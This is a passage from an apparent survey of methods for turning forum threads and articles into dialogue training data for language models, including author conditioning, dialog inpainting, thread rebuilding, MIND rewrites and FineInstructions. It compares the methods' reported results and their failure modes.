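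Boyd and colleagues at NVIDIA gave the model examples of how a person writes instead of a description. Their program takes up to eight of the user's highest-scoring comments from the same month, adds the messages those comments answered where available, and places them all before the conversation. It marks each token to show whether the person being imitated wrote it. To train on Dina's reply, the program would supply some of her comments from other threads, mark her turn as hers and mark the other three messages as someone else's. The model learns to predict only her turns.

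The earlier comments reduced a 355-million-parameter model's perplexity on new Reddit conversations from 19.39 to 18.92. Roughly doubling the model's size reduced it further, to 17.18. The version without earlier comments also had the speaker marks, so the experiment does not measure how much the marks contributed. Human raters were almost evenly split between the two versions, with the remaining votes neutral. They preferred the one with earlier comments 41% to 39% for matching the person's style, and the one without them 35% to 33% for fitting the conversation.

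Raters found the replies of the largest model, with 8.3 billion parameters, closer to the earlier comments of the person it was imitating than that person's own real reply, by 42% to 38%. In one example, it continued a conversation as a user who never capitalises "I", and it didn't capitalise it either. Real people vary more than a sample of eight comments suggests, so a model that relies on the sample can exaggerate that person's habits. In longer conversations, Boyd and colleagues saw a closer match in style but some loss of quality.

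PLATO-XL's method marks which messages come from the same author but gives no other information about who that author is. A transformer, the type of network behind recent language models, represents each token as a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. Bao and colleagues add another list, the role embedding, which encodes the writer's role. The person writing the reply gets role A, as do any earlier messages by that person. The other participants get B, C and so on. In the night-shift thread, Dina would be A and the other three would each have a different letter. The model can then learn that its next reply must be consistent with role A's earlier statements but need not be consistent with the nurse's. In a chat with one user, the program gives the model's turns role A and the user's turns role B.

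An earlier Baidu model, PLATO, assigned roles by alternating between two speakers, which works for crowdsourced chats between two people but mislabels a thread with four. Such errors may make a model worse. *EVA2.0* (2022), on a Chinese dialogue model, reports that role information hurt a model with 300 million parameters, and attributes this to training data that, like most data from public social media, didn't identify the speakers. Reddit records usernames, so its data has this problem only if developers discard them.

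| Remedy | What the model receives | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Rfou and colleagues | Learned numbers for the reply's author | True reply chosen from 100, with earlier messages in both cases | 55.5% | 63.5% |
| Mazaré and colleagues | Up to 100 sentences by the author | True reply chosen from 100 | 69.1% | 74.4% |
| Boyd and colleagues | Up to 8 earlier comments by the author | Perplexity (lower is better) | 19.39 | 18.92 |
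| Bao and colleagues | A role label on every message | Replies judged inconsistent | Not tested | 2.4% |

Only Bao and colleagues counted contradictions, and they did not train a PLATO-XL without role embeddings. They credit both the role embeddings and the model's size for its consistency. In the same kind of test, a Chinese version of PLATO-2 with 336 million parameters had a contradiction rate of 1.6%, compared with 0.4% for the Chinese PLATO-XL, so a model can be fairly consistent at a thirtieth of the size. Correct labels could plausibly reduce contradictions, since they supply the information that a bare path lacks, but the size of the effect is unknown.

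None of these methods prevents a model from generating false claims to be human. A persona makes those claims more consistent, and an accurate imitation of a Reddit user includes statements about having a job and children.

### Rebuilding a thread as a two-person conversation

Adding author labels leaves the path as people wrote it, but Huryn and colleagues built a new conversation from parts of a thread. The post's sentences, in their original order, become speaker 1's turns, so speaker 1 is mostly one person with one history. Pieces of the comments become speaker 2's turns.

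The program chooses the next comment using a ranker, a model that scores how well a candidate follows the conversation so far. The main ranker is BERT, fine-tuned on Multi-Session Chat to predict whether one message follows another. Its input is the last two turns and the candidate. The score is the model's rating for "next" minus its rating for "not next".

For example, a post might say in three sentences that a bicycle chain keeps slipping, that the chain is only a month old, and that it slips only on hills. One commenter might ask whether the poster has measured the wear and add that a bent part caused the same trouble on hills. Huryn and colleagues tried four versions of the program.

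- The greedy version takes the first sentence of the post, adds the whole comment that the ranker scores highest, and moves on to the second sentence. Here speaker 2 might start talking about hills before speaker 1 has mentioned them.
- The improved greedy version cuts comments into segments of up to three sentences, so it can use the question about wear by itself. It then discards the rest of that comment, because leftover pieces tend to sound out of place. The post's next sentence also competes with the segments. If it wins, speaker 1 says both sentences in one turn.
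- Beam search keeps several partial conversations at once and compares their total scores. A greedy program may spend a good comment on the first sentence when it would have fitted the third better. Beam search can recover from such a choice if another partial conversation saved the comment for later.
- Threading adds replies to the comments. If someone answered the question about wear with "Not yet", the program can put those words in front of speaker 1's next sentence. It favours short replies and gives more weight to how well the reply leads into that sentence than to how well it answers the comment.

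Two trained undergraduates judged the results on 50 posts from ten subreddits, using at most the first ten sentences of each post. They decided whether each turn was a normal response to the previous turn or a normal continuation of it.

| Version | Turns judged appropriate | Average turns per dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.1% | 13.9 |
| Improved greedy | 51.1% | 11.4 |
| Beam search keeping two conversations | 67.2% | 9.8 |
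| Beam search keeping four conversations | 58.9% | 9.8 |
| Threading, keeping two conversations | 75.4% | 12.2 |

Part of the improvement up to beam search may come from making fewer joins. When the program merges two sentences of the post, it keeps text that already belonged together and needs one fewer comment. Threading gained a further eight points while making the dialogues longer, so fewer joins can't explain that gain.

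Beam search did worse when it kept four candidate conversations than when it kept two. A wider search usually finds sequences with higher total scores, so the drop may mean that the ranker's scores don't match people's judgments, and that a wider search selects more of the replies the ranker overrates. The gap could also be partly chance, since the two judges agreed only weakly on the narrower beam's dialogues (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

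The judges compared each turn only with the one before it, which hides a larger problem. Speaker 2's turns all come from different comments, so each may still have a different author. Threading partly reintroduces this problem for speaker 1, because any user can write the bridging reply. The poster also wrote the whole post before anyone answered, so speaker 1 continues the story whatever speaker 2 says.

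In one published example, the post is about the death of a dog. Speaker 2 begins by suggesting that the loss is harder because the dog did not die naturally, but speaker 1 doesn't say how it died until the final turn. In between, speaker 2 recommends a support group and speaker 1 replies with the dog's age. Each commenter had read the whole post and answered it sensibly, but cutting the post into turns makes speaker 2 appear to know details before speaker 1 gives them.

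Using the threading version, Huryn and colleagues turned 28,686 posts into 10,098 dialogues, with filters before and after the conversion removing the rest. They compared 570 of these with dialogues from three existing datasets, two written by crowd workers and one, DailyDialog, taken from websites for learners of English. Two professional annotators scored each pair from −2 to 2, where a positive score favours the Reddit dialogue.

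| Compared with | More engaging | More natural |
|---|---|---|
| Blended Skill Talk (crowd workers mix knowledge, empathy and personality) | +0.49 | −0.21 |
| DailyDialog (scripted everyday conversations) | +0.77 | −0.03 |
| Topical Chat (crowd workers discuss supplied articles and facts) | −0.26 | −0.20 |

The rebuilt dialogues were thus more engaging than two of the three datasets and slightly less natural than all of them. They were least natural when they came from a subreddit of stories about working in shops, where posts are long narratives that suffer from interruption. Agreement between annotators was low, at 30.8% for engagement and 24.4% for naturalness. An earlier attempt with cheaper crowd workers produced random answers because most of them kept choosing the first dialogue without reading carefully. Huryn and colleagues did not train a dialogue model on the corpus, so its effect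 on one is unknown.

### Joining short exchanges into long ones

Rebuilding can also make conversations longer. In *Re3Dial*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note that dialogues in large pretraining corpora average no more than three turns. Their program takes a short exchange, finds another that could plausibly follow, and joins the two. It then searches for a continuation of the newly added exchange, and repeats this up to five times.

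The search depends on a retriever, a pair of networks that turn an exchange and a possible continuation into lists of numbers and score the match between them. Wen and colleagues trained it by cutting real dialogues in two. The second part of the same dialogue is the right continuation, c⁺, for the first part, q. Parts of other dialogues are wrong continuations, cᵢ⁻, and some of these share many words with q to make the task harder. The training reduces

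$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\,c^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\,c^+)} + \sum_i e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\,c_i^-)}}$$

where sim is the match score. The value is near zero when the right continuation scores far above the wrong ones.

Always taking the best match would make the corpus repetitive. Many exchanges begin with the same post, so the closest match to one is often another answer to that post. Laughter and other bland replies match almost anything. The program therefore rejects candidates that repeat a message or a long string of words already in the dialogue. It then picks randomly from the remaining top matches, giving an exchange already used r times a weight of 1/(r + 1).

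Joining five million Chinese exchanges this way raised the average length from 2.2 turns to 11.6. Wen and colleagues trained models on the original and the joined versions and measured perplexity on three sets of long Chinese conversations. They also tried joining exchanges at random and by shared keywords.

| Training data | New model | Existing general model | Existing dialogue model |
|---|---|---|---|
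| Original short exchanges | 193.5 | 13.1 | 59.6 |
| Joined at random | 170.6 | 14.9 | 61.8 |
| Joined by shared keywords | 192.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 |
| Joined by the Re3Dial retriever | 135.9 | 12.3 | 54.5 |

Numbers are comparable only within a column, because the columns use different vocabularies. Even random joining helped a model trained from scratch, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from training on longer sequences. Careless joining hurt pretrained models, and only the trained retriever lowered their perplexity. In a test with people, the model trained on the joined data also gave more sensible and informative replies when the context was long. In one example, it referred back to the user's wish to be a fashion designer, mentioned nine turns earlier, while the model trained on short exchanges only agreed with the last remark.

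Joining exchanges into longer dialogues, however, makes the problem of many authors worse. A dialogue made of six exchanges may contain a dozen people, and the retriever uses only the latest exchange to search for the next. The first exchange can therefore involve a nurse and the sixth a lorry driver, as long as the topics shift gradually. The retriever also makes mistakes between adjacent exchanges. In a test of discourse coherence, it chose the true continuation 68.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Wen and colleagues show that such data teaches a model to use distant context, but they did not separately measure whether it also teaches the model to contradict what it said there.

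### Rewriting threads as flashcards

Developers can also have a language model rewrite the thread, much as they do with articles. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a dataset named Reddit To Flashcards. The developers selected subreddits on academic subjects and paired posts with comments. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turn each pair into multiple-choice questions and answers, using seven formats for variety.

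The dataset has 21.6 billion tokens. The developers used 5.9 billion of them in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses a smaller body of better text. This sample made up 5.9% of the midtraining mix and contained 101 million documents, averaging only about 58 tokens each.

To test the dataset, the developers continued training a model on 10 billion tokens, half flashcards and half web text, and compared it with one trained on web text alone. The flashcards raised the average score on multiple-choice tests outside science and mathematics by more than two points. The gain was three points on MMLU, a widely used exam covering dozens of subjects. None of the reported gains concern conversation. Because the flashcards and the tests share a format, some of the improvement may come from practice at multiple choice and some from the facts on the cards.

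Flashcards avoid the problem of mixed authors because they have no speakers whose jobs or families must stay consistent. But they also lose almost everything that made the thread a conversation. If the bicycle post and a comment about worn chains were turned into a flashcard, the result might be a question about why an old chain slips, with four options. The follow-up question about the chain's age and the objection that mileage matters more would be gone, so the model would practice picking an answer to a complete question but not finding out what the other person meant. A multiple-choice answer also leaves little room to show that a commenter was only guessing, and if the comment was wrong, the answer key may be wrong too.

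## Turning one author's text into a dialogue

A dialogue made from one author's article cannot mix up several people's jobs and opinions, but half of the conversation is missing. *Dialog Inpainting* (Dai, Chaganty and colleagues, 2022) compares the task to overhearing one side of a phone call and guessing the other. Its method treats each sentence of an article as the writer's turn and has a model generate an imagined reader's turns in between.

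Dai and colleagues at Google wanted training data for systems that answer a series of questions about one subject. They considered forum threads unsuitable because so much of their text is anecdote and opinion. Crowd workers rarely knew the subject, and the largest datasets of this kind held only about 10,000 conversations each. Articles, by contrast, often come from experts who try to anticipate a reader's questions.

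### How dialog inpainting works

The model that writes the missing turns, called the inpainter, learns from existing dialogues. A program hides one randomly chosen turn, and the inpainter has to reproduce it from the turns before and after it, whereas an ordinary dialogue model uses only the turns before.

Let d = (u₁, …, u_T) be a complete dialogue and d_m(t) the same dialogue with turn t hidden. Training minimises

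$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{E}_{u_t \sim d}\left[\log p_\theta(u_t \mid d_{m(t)})\right]$$

where 𝒟 is the set of training dialogues, θ stands for the model's parameters, and 𝔼 averages over the random choice of turn. The loss is small when the inpainter gives the true turn a high probability. A hidden turn with a probability of 0.3 adds about 1.2 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.03 adds about 3.5.

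Dai and colleagues built the inpainter from T5, a Google model that takes in one piece of text and produces another. The input is a dialogue in which a number marks each speaker and a special symbol replaces the missing turn. The output is that turn.

To convert an article, the program puts a gap before every sentence. The inpainter's input marks each gap as a second person's turn, but doesn't indicate that this person should ask questions. The program therefore adds an opening line from the writer: "Hello, I am an automated assistant and can answer questions about", followed by the article's title.

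The inpainter has learned to fill only one gap at a time, so the program works from left to right. Suppose an article titled "Bicycle chain" has three sentences:

1. "A bicycle chain carries power from the pedals to the rear wheel."
2. "Its pins and rollers wear down with use, which makes the chain longer."
3. "A worn chain can slip over the teeth of the sprockets."

| Step | What the inpainter sees | What it might write in the gap |
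|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening line, gap, sentence 1 | What does a bicycle chain do? |
| 2 | Opening line, question 1, sentence 1, gap, sentence 2 | Does it ever wear out? |
| 3 | Opening line, question 1, sentence 1, question 2, sentence 2, gap, sentence 3 | What happens when it gets longer? |

Each new question becomes part of the context for the next, so the second and third can refer to the chain as "it". A bad question also stays in the context and can cause errors in later questions. The inpainter's input always ends with the sentence that the new question must lead to, so it includes the answer but none of the article after that.

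Dai and colleagues applied the method to 11.4 million passages from Wikipedia and 8.4 million from other web pages, using at most the first six sentences of each. The resulting datasets, WikiDialog and WebDialog, together contain 19.8 million dialogues and about 83 million questions. Converting the Wikipedia passages with the largest inpainter, which has 11 billion parameters, would cost about $4,560 in rented computing time.

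### Where the imagined reader's habits come from

The inpainter writes all of the reader's turns, so the dialogues it was trained on affect the whole corpus. Dai and colleagues trained three versions to compare the effects.

- PT learned from PublicDialog and TaskMaster. PublicDialog, first used for LaMDA, has 2 million two-person dialogues from public forums that passed LaMDA's filters for quality and safety. TaskMaster is a small set of crowdsourced dialogues, from which they took those about booking restaurants and film tickets.
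- OQ learned from OR-QuAC and QReCC, two sets of human-written question-and-answer dialogues with about 19,000 dialogues between them.
- PTOQ learned from all four.

Dai and colleagues rejected forum text as a source of answers, but two of the three inpainters learned how a reader talks from forum users. Most PublicDialog dialogues have only two turns. When the program hides the first turn, the inpainter predicts a post from its reply, which resembles working out a question from its answer. When the program hides the second, the inpainter predicts the reply from the post. Partly because PublicDialog has few later turns to train on, Dai and colleagues also included TaskMaster, where dialogues typically have ten turns.

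Human raters compared dialogues from 200 Wikipedia passages with OR-QuAC dialogues that people had written about the same passages. Three raters judged each turn.

| Rating | PT | OQ | PTOQ | Written by people (OR-QuAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's turn seeks information | 94.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| It follows up on an earlier turn | 53.9% | 50.5% | 57.9% | 47.4% |
| It is very specific | 79% | 59.3% | 71.7% | 82.6% |
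| It is not specific at all | 6% | 12% | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| The answer is sufficient or perfect | 84.3% | 80.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% |
| The answer is perfect | 31.9% | 33.4% | 24.4% | 39.8% |

PT was not trained on any question-answering datasets, so the opening line was evidently enough to make it generate questions nearly all the time. The exceptions sound like forum replies. For example, after one sentence about a song, the imagined reader exclaims and wonders whether the song entered the charts at number one.

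OQ's questions always sought information but were vague twice as often as PT's. Wu, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Conversations from Unlabeled Documents using Automatic Response Segmentation*, found a likely reason in OQ's training data. About 23% of the dialogues in QReCC contain a question asking whether the article has any other interesting aspects. A person who has not read the article can sensibly ask this to change the subject, but an inpainter that has learned to produce the question can insert it before almost any sentence. Wu and colleagues noticed it often in WikiDialog.

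The high ratings also depend on the raters. Wu and colleagues put the same questions to Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, using 50 WikiDialog passages, and the workers judged that 87.1% of the reader's turns sought information.

### What the retrieval gains measure

Dai and colleagues tested the data by training retrievers to search a large collection for the passage that answers the latest question in a dialogue. They cut each inpainted dialogue off after a question and used the source passage as the correct result. They deleted from the passage any sentences that had already appeared in the dialogue, so that the retriever couldn't succeed by matching identical strings.

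The score is mean reciprocal rank. A retriever gets 1 if the right passage comes first in its list, ½ if it comes second, ⅓ if third, and so on. The table gives averages multiplied by 100. CAsT-19 and CAsT-20 are small tests from an annual research competition.

| Test | Best earlier retriever listed | T5 retriever without inpainted data | T5 retriever with WikiDialog and WebDialog |
|---|---|---|---|
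| QReCC | 41.8 | 55.7 | 60.7 |
| OR-QuAC | 61.6 | 56.9 | 68.7 |
| CAsT-19 | 74.0 | 61.0 | 74.1 |
| CAsT-20 | 50.1 | 34.3 | 51.3 |

The paper's headline relative gain of up to 40% is on QReCC. Most of that gain came from the T5 retriever, which was 13.9 points ahead of the earlier system before the inpainted dialogues added another 5. The dialogues added more on the other tests, between 12 and 17 points, but on the two CAsT tests this only brought the retriever level with the best earlier system or slightly ahead of it.

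In another comparison, inpainted data improved a retriever more than the forum dialogues the inpainter had learned from. Dai and colleagues trained a smaller retriever directly on PublicDialog and TaskMaster, and it scored 59.5 on OR-QuAC. It scored 64.0 with WikiDialog data from the PT inpainter, which had learned from those same two sets.

These results show that the questions generally match their passages, but not that a model can learn to reply well from the dialogues, because a retriever only selects existing text. Dai and colleagues left building a model that writes the answers for future work.

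### Sentences that make poor replies

An author writes each sentence to follow the one before it, so it may not work well as an answer. Some sentences, such as "The following paragraphs describe the main types," answer no question a reader would naturally ask, but the inpainter still has to generate an utterance before them. Other sentences could answer a good question, but the inpainter fails to use the context and generates one that is too general, such as "What is the article about?"

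Even when the question is good, the writer's sentence may not sound like a reply. In the bicycle example, "Does it ever wear out?" is followed by a statement about pins and rollers, without a "yes". This hardly matters for a retriever, but a dialogue model trained to produce the writer's turns would learn to respond to questions by continuing an article.

In *Dialogizer*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2023) focused on making the questions fit the answers. They argue that training a model to fill gaps in dialogues gives it too little practice in matching questions with answers, and that a title is too broad a hint about what to ask. Their system has three additions.

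- In question-answer matching, the model sees a question with either its real answer or another answer from the same dialogue, and has to state whether the two match. The wrong answers are hard to reject because they concern the same subject.
- In topic-aware generation, the model receives keywords from the answer along with the dialogue. For the second bicycle sentence, these might be "pins", "rollers" and "wear".
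- When converting an article, the model writes several candidate questions for each gap. A scoring program named RQUGE rates how well each one fits the answer and passage, and the system keeps the best.

Hwang and colleagues compared versions of the system on Wikipedia text. Higher scores are better on every measure. USR-DR uses a retrieval task to rate a dialogue, and QRelScore measures how closely a question's words relate to its context.

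| Version | RQUGE | USR-DR, facts only | QRelScore, word level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap filling only | 2.76 | 0.646 | 0.466 |
| With both extra training tasks | 2.92 | 0.744 | 0.500 |
| With candidate selection only | 3.66 | 0.759 | 0.490 |
| With all three | 3.83 | 0.942 | 0.530 |

The rise in RQUGE means little, since the system selects questions by their RQUGE scores. On the other two measures, which are better evidence, the training tasks helped about as much as the selection. Crowd workers who compared 100 dialogues also preferred Dialogizer's questions for relevance, form and overall quality. But both Dialogizer and the inpainter it beat used a much smaller T5 model than the largest one Dai and colleagues used, so the experiment doesn't show whether Dialogizer improves on WikiDialog itself. Generating several candidate questions also makes conversion about 2.4 times slower.

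Dialogizer still requires a question before every sentence, but Wu and colleagues' system, SynCARS, does not. Its model fills each gap with either a question or an empty string, and an empty string joins the sentences on either side into one answer. In the bicycle article, it might leave the last gap empty and put the question "What happens to a chain as it ages?" before the last two sentences.

The model could not have learned this from OR-QuAC and QReCC, where at least 90% of answers are single sentences. Wu and colleagues added Dolly, a set of instructions and answers in which 43% of the answers have three or more sentences. They also deleted every training question containing the words "other interesting". The resulting dialogues average about 3.6 questions, compared with 4.9 in WikiDialog.

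| Rating | SynCARS, by people | WikiDialog, by people | SynCARS, by GPT-4 | WikiDialog, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question is very specific | 53.1% | 48.3% | 74.6% | 58.4% |
| Question is not specific at all | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 10.6% |
| Answer is perfect | 45.7% | 43.2% | 43.0% | 28.6% |

GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rated SynCARS dialogues much better than WikiDialog ones, while people rated them only slightly better. Wu and colleagues report that the differences in the human ratings for specificity and answer quality are statistically significant. However, the 50 passages supply only about 180 SynCARS questions and 250 WikiDialog questions, and chance alone could produce a gap of nearly ten points in samples of that size. The retrieval gain was also modest. With dialogues from 1% of the Wikipedia passages, a retriever scored 60.9 on OR-QuAC after training on SynCARS data and 60.1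 after training on WikiDialog. The SynCARS data was therefore at least as good, and it took less compute to make because its inpainter had 3 billion parameters instead of 11 billion.

Neither system changes the author's sentences, so the answers still don't sound like replies. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Document-Grounded Dialogue Pre-training*, used a paraphrasing model to reword the answer that their dialogue model would learn to produce. They made a million such dialogues from Wikipedia, in which the evidence is real but the conversation is invented, and added a million from Reddit threads that link to a web page. The Reddit replies are genuine, but the linked page may not support them, so they inserted a paraphrase of each reply at a random place in the page as artificial evidence for the model to find.

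Zhao and colleagues tested models on Doc2dial, a set of human-written dialogues in which an assistant must find the relevant part of a document and answer from it. A T5 model without the extra training scored 76.4 for finding the right text. Training it first on the Wikipedia dialogues raised the score to 76.9, and adding the Reddit dialogues raised it to 77.2. The benefit was much larger when the models had only five Doc2dial examples. The full method, which also trained the model to rely on the evidence, then scored 25.8 against 13.7. Synthetic dialogues of this kind seem most useful where developers have little human-written data. Zhao and colleagues did not test the effect of paraphrasing separately.

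### Rewriting a page as a conversation

Later language models could write both sides of a conversation without special training. In *MIND*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct passages from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages with 14.7 billion tokens. They asked the model to turn each passage into a conversation in one of seven styles, and always told it to stay faithful to the passage and add no new information.

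Akter and colleagues continued training a 7-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on 700 billion tokens, for another 50 billion. Two thirds of the additional text was mathematical, either the original pages or the rewritten ones, and the rest was ordinary web text. The comparison used about 4 billion tokens of OpenWebMath. GSM8K is a test of school arithmetic word problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

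| Form of the mathematical text | Roles in the conversation | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages | – | 13.0% | 4.9% | 45.9% |
| Rephrased pages | – | 11.7% | 5.5% | 46.2% |
| Two professors | Both are experts | 13.5% | 4.5% | 45.3% |
| Layman and know-all | A presenter answers a beginner's follow-up questions | 17.7% | 5.5% | 48.9% |
| Interview | An interviewer questions an expert | 20.9% | 5.9% | 47.0% |
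| Two students | They work on an assignment together | 21.3% | 6.2% | 48.8% |
| Teacher and student | The teacher solves the student's questions step by step | 22.7% | 6.0% | 47.9% |
| Debate | They exchange arguments and counterarguments | 24.0% | 6.1% | 47.6% |
| Problem solving | They analyse a problem and suggest solutions | 24.7% | 6.2% | 47.7% |
| All seven styles together | – | 26.4% | 7.2% | 50.2% |

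Six of the seven styles improved arithmetic considerably, but conversations between two professors did not. Akter and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a knowledge gap between the professors. Each assumes the other understands the subject, so neither explains much. These conversations also shared the most wording with the original pages.

Rewriting helps even when repetition is similar, although less repetition could account for part of the gains. Every model trained on about 33 billion mathematical tokens, so a model using the 4 billion original tokens repeated them about eight times. The seven styles together gave 43 billion tokens, enough to avoid repetition. With the whole of OpenWebMath, which needs only about two passes, a model trained on the original pages scored 20.5% on GSM8K, and one trained on student conversations made from them scored 27.3%.

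It is less clear that the benefit comes from the conversational form. The results for the rephrased pages show that rewriting by a strong model is not enough by itself. But rephrasing keeps roughly the same content, while most of the conversations add explanations and intermediate steps. A fair test of the dialogue form would compare the conversations with ordinary prose that had the same steps added by the same model. Akter and colleagues did not run that comparison, and their tests measure reasoning and knowledge, not the ability to hold a conversation.

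Dialogue also suits some material badly, such as code, which it breaks into fragments separated by talk. On four programming tests, a model trained on the original pages averaged 11.7%, while models trained on the seven conversational styles averaged between 8.5% and 12.5%. A model trained on rephrased pages averaged only 7.6%, partly because the rewriting model often removed the indentation that code needs.

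### Finding the question that a page answers

Many documents are too long or too orderly to break into a chat but would make a good answer to a single request. Instruction backtranslation treats a passage as the answer and has a model write an instruction that could have produced it. The name comes from machine translation, where developers create extra training pairs by translating text from the target language back into the source language. Developers usually start with a small set of human-written instructions and answers. They train a model to predict each instruction from its answer, then run it on passages from the web. For the bicycle article, the model might write "Explain what a bicycle chain does and how it wears out." Developers then train an assistant in the normal direction, from instruction to answer.

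This resembles inpainting with a single gap at the start, and it doesn't require a question for every sentence. But the model still invents the request, and it may keep writing the same few kinds. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) instead started from questions and requests that people had written, and looked for documents that could answer them.

A small model turned about 21.5 million queries from forums, search engines, chat logs and existing datasets into about 18 million templates by replacing specific details with labelled blanks. One template is a question about the effects of a medical or psychological condition, with the condition left blank. For each template, the model also described the kind of document that could supply the missing details and the answer.

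A search program then compares these descriptions with a document and picks six templates. It searches with one summary of the whole document and five summaries of different parts, so that the questions don't all concern the opening. Another model fills in the blanks in each template and marks the text that answers the question. It may reword the text a little and add an introduction, but it must copy at least 80% of the answer from the document. A judge model then scores each question and answer pair from 1 to 5, and only pairs that score 4 or more are kept.

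Patel and colleagues trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on the pairs, without first training them on ordinary documents. Within each part of the table, all methods used the same source documents and the same number of training tokens. MixEval tests mainly knowledge, and MT-Bench-101 rates answers to everyday requests out of 10. In AlpacaEval, another model chooses the better of two answers.

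| Training data | MixEval | MixEval, hard questions | MT-Bench-101 | FineInstructions preferred in AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **23 billion tokens** | | | | |
| Original documents | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.9 | 73.6% |
| Instruction Pre-Training | 19.8% | 16.7% | 2.4 | 68.2% |
| FineInstructions | 31.7% | 19.2% | 2.8 | – |
| **300 billion tokens** | | | | |
| Original documents | 24.0% | 17.1% | 3.5 | 63.6% |
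| Rephrased documents | 22.8% | 18.4% | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| Generated questions and answers | 27.1% | 18.9% | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| Nemotron-CC mixture | 24.5% | 16.7% | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0% | 21.8% | 3.9 | – |

Instruction Pre-Training adds questions and answers in the style of academic tests, and the Nemotron-CC mixture combines rephrasing, questions and lists of facts.

FineInstructions came first on every measure. The comparison with original documents somewhat favors it, since all the tests measure how well a model answers requests, and a model trained only on documents has had little practice at that. The generated questions and answers are a closer comparison, and FineInstructions still scored about six points higher than they did on MixEval. Those generated questions often make sense only next to their source document, such as one asking which club Helen likes. FineInstructions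 pairs make sense on their own, come from real queries and have passed a judge. Patel and colleagues found that the judge improved results, especially on AlpacaEval, but the main comparison doesn't separate the effects of the other differences.

FineInstructions expects its models to do worse than ordinary ones at predicting documents, but it didn't measure perplexity. It ran MT-Bench-101 with single requests, although the benchmark is designed for conversations of several turns. The experiment supports using FineInstructions to train models to answer requests, but it doesn't show the effect on longer conversations.

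As with the PT inpainter, many of the reader's questions come from forums. When Patel and colleagues applied the method to the larger collection, about 27% of the resulting questions came from Reddit templates and half came from GooAQ, a set of questions that people might type into Google.

### Keeping or replacing the author's words

The methods differ in how much of the finished dialogue a model writes, and this affects the errors they can introduce.

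| Method | Who writes the reader's side | Who writes the answers | Automatic check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialog inpainting | Inpainter | Author, one sentence at a time | None described |
| Dialogizer | Inpainter with keywords | Author, one sentence at a time | Picks the best candidate question |
| SynCARS | Inpainter | Author, up to three sentences at a time | None described |
| FineInstructions | Real users, with details filled in by a model | Author, for at least 80% of the text | Judge model must give 4 or 5 out of 5 |
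| MIND | Language model | Language model | Drops conversations under 50 tokens |

Keeping the author's words prevents a model from changing the facts in an answer, but a question can still change what the answer means. Suppose an author writes that a factory closed in 1982 and, in the next sentence, that the town's population fell by a third. If the inpainter generates the question "What effect did the closure have?" between them, the dialogue implies that the closure caused the decline, which the author never wrote. Dai and colleagues checked for one harmful form of invention by searching for terms about race, gender and similar characteristics next to negative adjectives, where the passage had not mentioned those terms. They found such combinations in 0.2% to 0.5% of dialogues, which would be roughly 23,000 to 57,000 in WikiDialog, but could not tell how many were biased without expert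 review.

Copying also preserves the author's mistakes and can make them seem more authoritative. In one published FineInstructions example, the source is a message to a mailing list about insulin pumps, in which people argue about flossing. One writer mentions that gum disease and dry mouth often accompany diabetes. The system pairs this remark with the question "what effects does diabetes have?" and keeps the writer's misspellings in the answer. A remark about teeth becomes a general medical answer, with no sign that it came from a stranger in an argument.

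When a model writes the answers too, it can invent the content itself. One of MIND's published conversations comes from a page with an exam question but no solution. It asks how much of an alloy containing 60% tin one should add to 100 kg of an alloy containing 25% tin, so that the mixture has between 40% and 50%. If x is the amount in kilograms, then

$$0.4 \le \frac{25 + 0.6x}{100 + x} \le 0.5$$

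The left side gives x ≥ 75 and the right side gives x ≤ 250. In the generated dialogue, two professors set up the quantities correctly but skip the calculation. One proposes 80 to 240 kg, which is a wrong option, and the other agrees and offers congratulations. The prompt had told the model to add nothing, but a conversation about a problem seems to call for a solution, so the model supplied one. A model trained on this text learns a wrong answer and learns to give answers without working them out.

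Akter and colleagues tried using the rewriting model to detect poor conversations, but it rated about 96% of 140,000 conversations as good. They also labelled 20 conversations by hand for correctness, faithfulness, preservation of information and new knowledge. People judged them correct 98% of the time and the model 96%, so outright errors may be uncommon, although the sample is tiny. Overall scores from people and the model were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.03). People penalised missing information, which the model often overlooked. The model also gave credit for new knowledge when a conversation contained hard-to-verify claims from outside the passage. Akter and colleagues abandoned the scoring and kept only the minimum-length filter.

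Rewriting can lose material as well as add it. When the model was given 2,000 tokens of source text, it wrote conversations of only about 1,000 tokens, which were effectively summaries. Akter and colleagues therefore split the pages into 500-token pieces, and the resulting conversations were longer than the source. Splitting the pages keeps more detail, but the model can't use an explanation that appears in another piece.

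These risks are hard to separate from the benefits. MIND's prompts forbid new information, yet the conversation style that stayed closest to the original wording helped least, and Akter and colleagues attribute the other styles' better results to explanations that the model added. Such explanations are only as reliable as the model that writes them. Most of the gain remained when Akter and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter Llama with an 8-billion-parameter version. Problem-solving conversations written by the smaller model raised the GSM8K score to 22.4%, compared with 24.7% for the larger model and 13.0% for the original pages.

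Relying on one model also tends to make the dialogues alike. The inpainter always picks the most probable next word, so it writes the same question for the same context, and a stock question, such as one about other interesting aspects, can recur in millions of dialogues. MIND varies the roles, but a single model writes all of them. FineInstructions does the most to avoid this on the reader's side. Its billion or so questions use 4.3 million different templates, none of which accounts for more than 0.09% of the total. The templates are based on queries from real users, so their variety does not depend on the rewriting model.

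## What each source teaches about conversation

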